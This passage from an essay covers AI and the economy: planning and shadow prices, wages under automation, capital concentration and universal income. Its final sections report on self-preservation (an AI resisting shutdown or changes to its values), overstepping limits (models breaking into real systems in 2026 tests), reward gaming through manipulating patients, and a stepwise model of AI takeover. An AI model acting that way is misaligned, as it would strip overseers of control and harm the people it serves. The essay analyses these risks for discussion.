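By then Friedrich Hayek had moved the argument away from equations. His 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" pointed out that nobody has all the data. One person knows about a half-empty lorry, and another about surplus stock in a back room. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. When tin gets scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has flooded or somebody has found a new use for it.

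A planner therefore faces three problems that people often treat as one. It has to compute the best plan, collect the knowledge needed to compute it, and obtain knowledge that nobody has until companies compete. AI helps much more with the first problem than with the third.

### Prices inside a plan

Suppose a planner without money has 140 tonnes of steel. It can make tractors, which take 1 tonne each, and buses, which take 4. When people have t tractors, one more adds about 30 − t units of benefit. When they have b buses, one more adds about 100 − 2b. The planner wants to maximize total benefit.

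As with the chips divided between cancer research and flood forecasting, the best plan is the one in which the last tonne of steel adds the same benefit in either use. Calling that benefit p,

30 − t = (100 − 2b)/4 = p, with t + 4b = 140

The solution is 20 tractors, 30 buses and p = 10. Economists call p the shadow price of steel, meaning the benefit that one more tonne would add. It gives a tractor a price of 10 and a bus a price of 40. The planner gets these prices as part of the solution, without setting out to find them. It could then announce them and let the factories decide how much to make. If managers kept making tractors as long as another one added more than 10 units of benefit, and buses as long as another added more than 40, they would arrive at the same plan without seeing it.

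With other amounts of steel, the best plan changes as follows:

| Steel (tonnes) | Tractors | Buses | Shadow price of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 140 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 185 | 25 | 40 | 5 |
| 230 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

With 230 tonnes of steel, people have all the tractors and buses they want, and the shadow price falls to zero. With less, the shadow price is positive whether or not the planner looks at it.

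This answers part of Mises's argument. A planner that knew what platinum would add in each use could work out, without a market in platinum, that it is too valuable for rails. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics, developed planning methods that produce such prices.

But shadow prices aren't money, because nobody earns, saves or spends them. They serve only one of money's functions, which is to provide a common unit for comparing things. A planner could therefore abolish money, but it couldn't plan well without something like prices.

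### Computing the plan

Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) reports that since the 1930s some socialists have answered Mises and Hayek by saying that better computers would make planning work. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the Soviet economy. Its budget was more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the authorities refused to fund it.

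The usual tool for large plans is linear programming, which finds the best plan when inputs and outputs change in fixed proportions. (The steel example has diminishing benefits, but a planner could approximate each curve with short straight lines.) In November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One of them is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes has a limit that depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the data have, and the limit grows no faster than some fixed power of those numbers. In February, Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, still described whether such an algorithm exists as an open question, the ninth on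 a famous list by the mathematician Stephen Smale.

The algorithm settles a deep theoretical question, but it changes little for a planner. Efficient methods for linear programming have existed since 1979, and companies routinely use them on very large problems. The new algorithm still needs more steps as the plan gets bigger, and it can't handle choices that come in whole units, such as whether to build a bridge.

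The number of products in an economy could greatly affect how long it takes to plan. The textbook way to solve n simultaneous equations takes roughly n³ steps. For an economy with a million products, a computer that does a billion billion steps a second would need about a second, not far from Lange's guess. But a loaf in Oslo today isn't the same product as a loaf in Bergen tomorrow. If each product came in 10,000 versions by place and date, the same computer would need about 32,000 years. Planners could shorten the calculation enormously because most products need only a few inputs, and a superintelligence would presumably find better shortcuts.

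AI can already design good algorithms for some planning problems. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) tested language models on managing stock, directing queues and choosing which products to offer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method in almost every case, even when it had to write its algorithm before seeing the particular numbers. Of the three difficulties, computation now looks the least likely to stop a superintelligent planner. But Baek's problems were well specified, so the models did not have to gather the facts themselves.

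### Collecting the knowledge

Suppose the planner with 140 tonnes of steel has overestimated how much people like buses, and the formula for the value of another bus should start at 64 instead of 100. The best plan is then 28 tractors and 28 buses, with a shadow price of 2. The planner would still make 20 tractors and 30 buses and value steel at 10, five times too much. No improvement in the algorithm would reveal the mistake, but a shop that couldn't sell its buses would notice it, and so would Lange's board.

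In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data that a company can copy and send, and it lets a central office process far more data than any human manager could. Hayek's shopkeeper once knew more about his customers than a distant executive did, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn much of what he knew from checkout data.

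They model this with a headquarters and a number of local managers, for example in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still use that knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. Central ownership weakens that incentive but lets headquarters coordinate the cafés. Let N be the number of cafés, K the number that headquarters can keep track of, and α the fraction of the value of her extra effort that a manager could get on her own. Central ownership is sure to be better if coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by more than

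(N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only ten of them needs coordination to make effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI lets it follow all 100, a gain of just over 20 percent is enough. (If the managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, the model favours local ownership.)

Some of the evidence predates modern AI. In the 1980s, each Mrs. Fields Cookies shop received instructions from a computer system on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The share of American retail sales made by retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

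This is reasonable evidence that information technology helps large companies grow. It is much weaker evidence that an economy could do without prices, because Mrs. Fields bought flour at a market price and learned what its cookies were worth by selling them. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, also doubts that a model of companies supports conclusions about command economies. He adds that AI could have the opposite effect, because much of a chain's unwritten knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply, is at headquarters, and café owners who could get it from an AI might leave the chain.

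Daron Acemoglu, in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, takes a position in between. He calls it "a very big if" whether AI could do all the computing and data collection that markets do, and he quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge in question "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". But he doubts that markets will keep information dispersed, because a few companies develop the leading AI models and much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same one.

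Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* defends Hayek with the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a customer asking for more time to repay a loan, but can't list the cues she is responding to. Engineers could train an AI on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, and would probably leave out whatever seemed unimportant. Cosmos admits that people once said similar things about driving, which machines now do well. It replies that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, while the manager has to interpret what another person means. That distinction may not last. An AI that conducted thousands of loan meetings itself, and saw which customers repaid, wouldn't depend on what somebody else chose to record.

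Finding out what people want would be harder. If a planner asks who most wants the flat overlooking the park, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. A price discourages this because the winner has to give something up. Honest people can also be wrong about themselves, as Abel and Johnson's readers were about what they would pay for an AI's story. A planner could give everyone 100 points a month to spend and see what they chose. That would work better than a questionnaire, but if people could save and trade the points, they would be a form of money.

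### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, over the rest of the company's objections, and it succeeded. Cosmos uses this story to argue that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. People came to want Walkmans partly because they saw them, so a planner couldn't have discovered that demand before 1979 by learning what everyone already wanted.

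Boettke and Candela's central argument in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) is that computing power can't replace the discovery that happens when companies compete. Dapprich and Greenwood reply in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that advances in technology do affect whether socialist planning is feasible.

The discovery argument is very strong against a planner that only calculates from existing data, but weaker against one that experiments. A superintelligence could make 500 Walkmans, put them in shops in one town and see what happened. With cheap robots, it could test far more products than Sony ever did.

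Competition still has one advantage, because companies don't need one another's permission to try something. Morita had to overrule his colleagues, but he didn't have to persuade other electronics companies. A single planner would have to run experiments that it expected to fail, often enough to find out where it was wrong. It could make that a rule, but if all its parts shared a blind spot, they might never think of the right experiment. Trammell similarly worries that copies of one AI researcher would share the same biases.

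### If AI ran the companies

Most replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that people run the businesses, and some would be much weaker if AI ran them instead. A human bank manager can't pass on what she senses, but an AI could send its entire memory to a central system without putting it into words, or could itself be a copy of that system. It also wouldn't need to own a café to have a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, if its designers had succeeded in giving it that aim.

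Knowledge Problem objects instead that machines can't judge what is worth having because people have to tell them what to care about. This seems only partly right. Computing power can't give a planner the goal it needs, but a planner with a goal and good information about what people like could value a tonne of steel without consulting a human each time.

Distance would also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a local machine can make its own decisions and still be part of the same planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that even an economy run entirely by AI would have to make some decisions locally, since signals take time to travel and a machine on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. That machine could follow a shadow price, as the factory managers did with tractors and buses.

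A superintelligent planner would still have to run experiments, and it would still have difficulty learning what people want, since customers would still be human. Neither task requires private ownership of factories. The best remaining reason to expect market prices is that the AI systems might have different owners or aims. Two companies that want the same copper can't settle the matter by computing an optimal plan, because each would want a different plan. They would have to trade, fight or accept a common authority.

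### One AI in control of everything

Some of the people who argue most firmly that money will outlast an intelligence explosion make an exception for a world where a single AI does all the planning. This might happen if one system got far enough ahead to take over, or if several merged. Others doubt that any system would get such a lead before rivals appeared. It is a separate question whether humans could keep control of a system that did.

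Such an AI could use shadow prices to divide steel between factories without paying anyone. It might also let its parts bid for the steel with tokens if that made the computation easier. Citizens would never need to see the prices or tokens. Neurath's moneyless economy would then be possible, and probably far more efficient than any he could have run himself.

What people got would depend on how the AI weighed their interests. In the steel example, a benefit to a farmer counts the same as a benefit to a bus passenger. If the planner counted farmers' benefits twice, the best plan would change from 20 tractors and 30 buses to about 25 tractors and 29 buses. Each plan is optimal by its own weights, and no algorithm can show which weights are right. In a market, the weights depend on how much money people have, which is hardly fair, but many people can influence these weights by working, saving,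 giving or voting for different taxes.

Money also lets people buy things without justifying their choices. Someone who wants to spend a month's pay on a telescope or a bad painting needs only a willing seller, and if one refuses, she can try another. Under a single planner, she would get the telescope only if the planner judged it worth the materials. A benevolent AI might well give it to her, and might understand her reasons better than her family did, but if it refused, she would have no other supplier to try.

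Acemoglu's main objection to AI socialism is about power of this kind. He writes that about five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s because Stalin took as much grain as he could, not because he failed to compute the right allocation. Stalin had enough information and used it to take the grain, so better planning would have made him more dangerous. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralised economic power can become political power, and that people may have less reason to educate themselves when somebody else makes the decisions.

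A planner that cared what people wanted could run production without money, give everyone an equal income in points, and let them spend the points as they liked. This is close to Lange's scheme of 1936, with an AI in place of the central planning board. The AI would learn more about what people want from their spending than from questionnaires, so even a planner able to abolish money might prefer to keep something very like it for its citizens. But citizens would have no other source of income, and the AI could cut off anyone's points at any time.

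## Who would own the output

Even if an automated bakery sold bread for a tenth of a cent a loaf, a person with no money and nothing to sell couldn't buy any. However rich an economy is, people need some claim on what it produces, and most adults now get theirs by working. Patel notes that over the long run about 60 percent of income has gone to wages. The rest has gone to the owners of machines, land, buildings and companies.

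Economists call the share of income paid as wages the labour share. In the United States it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). However, Imas mentions research that finds no fall if statisticians keep their accounting methods constant.

Wages can rise while the labour share falls. If output per worker rose tenfold and the labour share fell from 60 percent to 12, the average wage would double. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would now raise average wages and lower the labour share, although pay might fall in some sectors. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers the labour share only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above one. Most current estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, but machines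 that could do every job would replace workers easily.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy made up of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. People can do all of them, and machines can do a growing share, m. Suppose there are ten robots for every worker, a robot is as good as a person at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Until m reaches ten-elevenths, their equations give

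output per worker = 1 / (m²/10 + (1 − m)²)

wage = (1 − m)² × (output per worker)²

| Share of tasks robots can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first automation is good for workers. Robots take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work is scarce and well paid. Beyond about 70 percent automation, too many people compete for too few tasks. Once robots can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, an extra person adds exactly as much to output as an extra robot and earns the same. Wages can therefore collapse while some jobs still need people. The fall is steeper when tasks are even harder to substitute for one another. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages drop by about 85 percent as the share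 of automated tasks rises from roughly 83 to 91 percent.

More robots would raise wages, as long as some tasks still needed people. With 100 robots per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages in their simulation rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that labour income can survive as the last human tasks disappear, if capital grows fast enough or technology makes the remaining workers much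 more productive.

At full automation, though, the wage in the table stays at or below 1 however many robots there are. It could rise higher if there were enough jobs that society reserves for people, such as judge or priest, or enough services that customers want from a human.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less gloomy. He also expects pay to fall to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income to approach zero as computing power grows. But he argues that total wages would be at least as high as before advanced AI. If some workers moved to a town without AI and produced everything in the old way, they would earn their old wages, so a competitive economy would have to pay workers as a group at least that much to stay.

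The town also needs tractors, land and electricity, and AI companies might outbid it for all three. Restrepo says his argument assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. This is probably why wages can't collapse in his model but can in Korinek and Suh's. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if he is right, his result applies to workers as a group, and some could lose heavily when AI learns the last task in their profession.

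Wages could also fall below what a person needs to live. Suppose land and minerals earn 10 percent of all income and machines can do all the work. In Korinek and Suh's equations, if robots and workers together become a thousand times as numerous and technology doesn't improve, the wage halves, while income from land and minerals rises about 500-fold. Technology would only have to double productivity to restore the wage, so the fall isn't inevitable. But food and housing also need land. If a robot could do a day's work for $2, and a day's food and shelter cost $3, no employer would pay a person enough to survive.

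*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's estimate that this has about a 33 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 67 percent chance within a century. Those numbers depend on guesses about when machines will be able to do everything and how cheap food will be by then.

### Why capital could matter more than ever

If wages became a small part of income, what people could buy would depend mostly on what they owned. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that this would remove an old check on inequality. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and the wages of people who can use them rise. Robots that need no workers would stay useful no matter how many there were. Nearly everything would then eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived,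 or to their heirs, especially those who saved the most.

Company shares are already very unevenly distributed. The wealthiest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, which Trammell considers almost uniquely unsuited to profiting from automation. Some of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to small investors. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

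Wealth might also buy more power than it does today. A billionaire who wants to build rockets has to recruit talented engineers, who are rare and may prefer to work for someone else. If AI could do the engineering, she could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as she could pay for. People who started with nothing would lose their usual ways of catching up, such as a career or a start-up. Governments would have less reason to educate and please their citizens if they no longer depended on them for taxes, work or military service.

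Trammell thinks democracy could survive this, partly because ordinary people might still cause enough harm that governments would have to listen to them. A reader of the essay replied that a virus threatens people much more than machines, and that a government would have good reason to want fewer people who could make one. The reply seems right, and a political system that depended on such threats would in any case be frightening to live under.

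A more reassuring reply is that people can be very unequal without being poor. Suppose all American income came from shares and the economy were 100 times as large. The poorer half would get 1 percent of the total, which equals all of today's national income, so their average income would be twice today's national average. But 42 percent of Americans own no shares, so many people in the poorer half would get nothing.

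Charity could in principle fill the gap, but only if the owners chose to give. Suppose American billionaires have $6 trillion in total. After 16 doublings they would have about 65,000 times as much, and 1 percent of that would be enough to give every person on Earth about $500,000. Sixteen doublings would take 16 years at the pace Binder calculates for a fully robotic economy, or about 42 years at 30 percent annual growth. That much growth is also more than the sunlight reaching Earth could easily support. If the billionaires gave away 10 percent instead, fewer than 13 doublings would be enough.

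Others doubt that the gains would be so concentrated. On Patel's podcast, Imas contrasts electricity, which mostly benefited the people and businesses that used it, with social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. If AI models that anyone can download stay only six to nine months behind the best, AI might be more like electricity. Companies of every kind would then profit, and an ordinary index fund, which holds shares in all of them, would capture much of the gain. Trammell points out that, excluding the smallest firms, private companies still account for less than a fifth of the total value of American business. Such widely shared gains would help people who can afford an index fund, but not those who have only their labour to sell.

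### Universal high income and Khosla's condition

In April 2026 Elon Musk wrote that the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI was a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque. This is a more generous version of the usual proposal, a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone without conditions.

Such a payment would take a much smaller share of national income after an industrial explosion. Giving everyone today's average income would cost all of today's national income, but only a tenth of the income of an economy ten times as large, which is the size Musk expects within about ten years. The payment would still have to keep rising, or people who lived on it would fall further behind in the competition for land and other scarce things.

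Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* objects that machines have taken over tasks for about 300 years without making jobs scarce. It cites translators, some of whom began specialising in legal and medical texts when AI made ordinary translation cheap. It argues that the payments would cause the joblessness Musk wants them to relieve, because they would tempt people to stay at home instead of looking for new work.

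This is a serious objection to paying a high income while there are still jobs to find. It matters little once machines can do everything better, because nobody then needs an incentive to look for work. The evidence on incentives is also mixed. According to Reason, it is well established that unconditional payments make people work less, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that experiments generally find only limited effects. No country has permanently paid everyone a basic income, let alone a high one.

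Vinod Khosla says money will stop mattering only if politics permits the abundance. Musk's proposal leaves out this condition. A government has to tax the owners of the machines and keep taxing them. According to Lichtenberg, Khosla warned in a 2024 essay that AI could let "a small elite" thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. Khosla favours a basic income but doesn't predict that governments will adopt one.

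Some things would stay scarce whatever politics allowed. That is a better criticism than one made on X, which called the premise "beyond ridiculous" because nurses and police officers won't work for free. The objection about nurses fails if robots do the nursing, or if taxes on robots pay the nurses. Khosla's condition would also have to hold year after year. Imas worries that people who depended on a cheque, and could no longer support themselves by working, would be at the mercy of whoever was in power.

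### Is saving for retirement pointless?

In January 2026 Musk said people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement over the next 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter". He later wrote on X that saving for the distant future was pointless "with the advent of super intelligent abundance", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future*.

Imagine two 45-year-old women who earn the same. One invests $5,000 a year in shares until she is 65, and the other spends the same amount. Suppose shares return 4 percent a year after inflation if AI changes little, and 20 percent if machines transform production.

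| What happens | The saver at 65 | The non-saver at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| No abundance | $149,000 and a state pension | A state pension |
| Abundance that reaches everyone | All ordinary goods, and money for scarce ones | All ordinary goods |
| Abundance that reaches only owners | About $930,000, and cheap goods to spend it on | No savings, and perhaps no way to earn |

The saver is better off at 65 in every row, but she has spent $5,000 less a year for 20 years. Musk's advice is reasonable only in the middle row, and even there the savings could help her get a house by the sea. In the last row, savings matter far more than they do today. Someone who was 80 percent sure of the middle row would still have a one-in-five chance of regretting not saving.

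There is a better case for saving somewhat less. A person who expects to be much richer at 65 has less reason to go without things at 45, when an extra $5,000 would make more difference to her life. But high returns are a reason to save more, since each dollar she saves would buy much more later. She could also lose savings if share prices collapsed or a government seized her assets.

Seven specialists interviewed by Business Insider rejected Musk's advice. One, the wealth manager Kristin Pugh, noted that earlier technologies raised productivity without spreading the gains evenly. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is optimistic about AI and has bet on it by owning an index fund. That seems more consistent than Musk's position, because someone who expects AI to multiply the world's output has an unusually good reason to own a share of that output.

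### Countries outside the AI supply chain

Only a few countries make leading AI models, advanced chips or the machines that produce them. For most of the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by giving their workers better equipment and methods. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop when robots make cheap labour unnecessary. Exports of natural resources could help some countries, but these account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

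Suppose foreigners own 80 percent of the robots and AI in a fully automated country. The country could produce a great deal, but 80 percent of the income would go abroad unless the government taxed it. If the American government paid a basic income, it would probably go only to Americans, so this country's citizens couldn't count on it.

On Patel's podcast, Trammell advises such countries to buy shares in the AI supply chain now, through a national investment fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. If a country built a fund worth a tenth of its annual income and the fund grew a hundredfold, it would be worth ten times that income. But the country might buy the wrong companies, or pay prices that already reflect the expected boom. Trammell would therefore also spend some money on training people to use AI, in case full automation takes a long time. Imas adds that poor countries sometimes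 adopt a technology faster than rich ones, as Nigeria did with mobile banking.

### Taxes and shared ownership

Redistribution should get easier in one way. Governments now hesitate to tax heavily because they want people to work hard and start companies, and that reason disappears when machines do both. Taxes would still slow growth. Suppose robots earn 30 percent a year and their owners reinvest all of it. If the government takes a fifth of that income and gives it to the public to spend, the stock of robots grows by 24 percent a year instead of 30. After 20 years it is 74 times as large instead of 190 times. But the payments grow at the same rate as the stock, so someone who got $1,000 in the first year now gets about $74,000.

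Owners might move their capital abroad to avoid the tax. If one of two similar countries raises its tax and investors put all their new money into the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in roughly a decade at a 5 percent return. Trammell calculates that at a 100 percent return this would take a year. A tax haven could then outgrow the countries trying to pressure it. He concludes that a lasting tax on capital would need much more international cooperation than exists now. Land can't move abroad, but a tax on land and natural resources can't raise more than the income they produce.

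Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first but would eventually raise very little compared with the size of the economy. In their model, AI software becomes plentiful, robots and chips become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to the owners of that hardware.

They favour either a basic income that rises with the income from capital or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the machines. A share grows automatically with the economy, whereas the owners of the machines would have a strong reason to lobby against raising a basic income. Universal basic capital would work only if people couldn't sell their shares, because many would otherwise sell early and have nothing later. Imas also likes making everyone a shareholder, but points out that somebody has to choose the companies, and today's leading AI company might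 be worthless by the time robots do most of the work. Trammell suggests that governments use a broad tax, such as one on consumption, to buy shares for everyone, instead of seizing part of whichever company is famous at the time.

A share in a robot factory is worth something only while whoever runs the factory respects the shareholder's claim. Growiec and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that AI systems will respect such claims, but they also describe an economy in which AI takes all the capital and decides how much income people get, possibly none.

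## How the same process could end in human extinction

If AI controlled everyone's income, as in the bleakest future that Growiec and colleagues describe, people could starve even if the AI was not hostile to them. Extinction might also happen if no AI had its own aims. Somebody could use an obedient AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, or companies and governments run by AI could gradually outbid people for the land and energy they need to survive.

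### The argument from misaligned goals

The best-known argument that AI could kill everyone comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, set out a more cautious version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a much more confident one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The shared core is roughly this:

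1. AI becomes much better than people at planning, research, persuasion and the other things that bring power.
2. Its goals differ from what people want.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and hard to achieve once somebody has switched the AI off. The AI therefore has a reason to gain resources and prevent its own shutdown.
4. People can't stop it.

The AI system then takes resources that people need to stay alive. Carlsmith argues that people might build such a system because AI that can make and carry out plans would be very useful, and a dangerous one might look safe enough to use.

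The argument doesn't assume that the AI is hostile or conscious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) bases it on competition for energy. Pursuing nearly any goal more effectively takes more energy, but the supply is finite, people need some of it, and the AI controls who gets it. An AI that only wanted to do more computing could therefore cover the world's farms with solar panels, or overheat Earth with waste heat from fusion, without making any decision about people.

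### Intelligence and power

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, called existential risk from AI "still science fiction", partly because AI systems were narrow agents working in very simple situations. That description was fair in 2022, but it is a poor fit for agents that can complete software projects lasting a day or more.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an objection that depends less on the state of the technology. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but say that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained by using better tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting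 elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, says that events have already disproved some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. It cites chess as a warning of how their argument could become outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player working with a machine can now do little better than accept its moves, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas.

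Their comparison also leaves out the hardest case, in which the AI advisers are not on the general's side and so don't make the general stronger than an enemy AI. If one company trained both the advisers and the enemy AI by the same method, the advisers might have the same flaw as the AI they were supposed to contain.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining dangerous power. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving each system only the access it needs for its task. These measures are sensible, and some would help against a misaligned AI as well as against hackers, but competition could weaken them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, the approval usually becomes a formality or the company loses to a less careful rival. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal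 Technology*, another reply, disputes that control without alignment would be enough.

### How AI could end up with the wrong goals

Bostrom argues that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so making an AI more intelligent wouldn't by itself give it better aims. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into steps, records the objection that this is contradictory, because the AI would have to be clever enough to cure cancer but too stupid to see that the cure mustn't kill everyone. But an AI could understand what people meant and still not want it, just as a tax lawyer may know what the legislature intended and still use a loophole to lower a client's bill.

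The people who choose what to train an AI for could give it the wrong goal. Growiec and Prettner cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Suppose a hospital trains an AI to raise patients' satisfaction scores. A weak AI can add five points by shortening waits or one point by flattering patients, so it shortens waits. A stronger AI could add eight points by shortening waits or 20 by manipulating patients, so it manipulates them. Both have the same goal, and the weaker one's good behaviour would have given the hospital false confidence in the stronger one.

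Training can also give an AI a different goal from the one its developers chose. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting things such as sex and comfort, and many use contraception. An AI that developers reward for honest answers might likewise end up pursuing the reward instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary testing to catch such problems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it got control of anything important. They treat deliberate deception as an engineering problem too, since testers can examine an AI's internal workings and use other AI systems to help.

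This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes every instruction literally, but it is weaker against an AI that behaves well because it knows people are testing it. Growiec and Prettner mention a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resisted a change to its values. An AI that resisted such a change skilfully would pass the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, unless the testers could read its aims directly.

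People would need to be able to correct even an AI with good aims. Suppose they ask it to make the economy grow, and ten years later scientists discover that a new industrial chemical is slowly poisoning everyone. If the AI resists changes to its instructions because they would interfere with its current goal, it will keep the factories running. But an AI that accepted every change would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who got access to it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "alignment survival story" for the hope that AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people succeed in giving it human values. They doubt this will happen, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human goals.

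### Why an AI might seek power

An AI with the goal of proving theorems can prove more with more chips, and none after someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire chips and avoid shutdown, even though it values neither for its own sake. Growiec and Prettner apply this reasoning to open-ended goals, whereas a task such as translating a letter can be finished.

The economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) suggests that even an AI with a limited goal might keep using resources. An AI that has to make a certain number of paperclips can never be completely sure it has made them, so it might keep checking. This seems a minor worry for systems that people train to finish tasks with a reasonable amount of resources.

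The model is more useful for understanding how a takeover might proceed. The AI takes resources from anyone less powerful and uses them to become more powerful. Suppose the AI starts with nothing, everyone else has $10 million, and the AI can overpower the weakest person for nothing and the next for $8 million. It then has $12 million. It can continue if overpowering the third person costs $11 million, but not if it costs $16 million. So an AI that wants all the resources can get them only if it has an easy start and each gain gives it enough to make the next one.

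An AI might hold back from becoming more powerful if that meant building another AI that specialises in gaining power, because it would then face the same control problem that people face now. This would restrain only an AI that didn't know how to pass on its goals to its successor.

### Misaligned behaviour in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a review Anthropic published in September 2026, provides some evidence on these questions. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

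Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model's problems included more deception and trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

These cases are evidence that training can produce AI that pursues a task past the limits people intended. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's testers had asked the models to attack computers, and recklessly continuing an attack is very different from planning to take control of the world's power stations.

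OpenAI's decision is also roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since tests found a problem and the company held the model back. But Anthropic's models did their damage during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to trust them with something important. And nobody can tell from the failures testers noticed how many they missed.

### What an intelligence explosion would add

A misaligned AI could be dangerous even if progress were slow. Ord gives several reasons an intelligence explosion would increase the danger. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research, company decisions, and society's ability to understand and respond. If progress became ten times as fast, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years of progress at the old pace. A company six months behind the leader would in effect be five years behind, so whoever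 was ahead, human or AI, would have fewer rivals able to resist.

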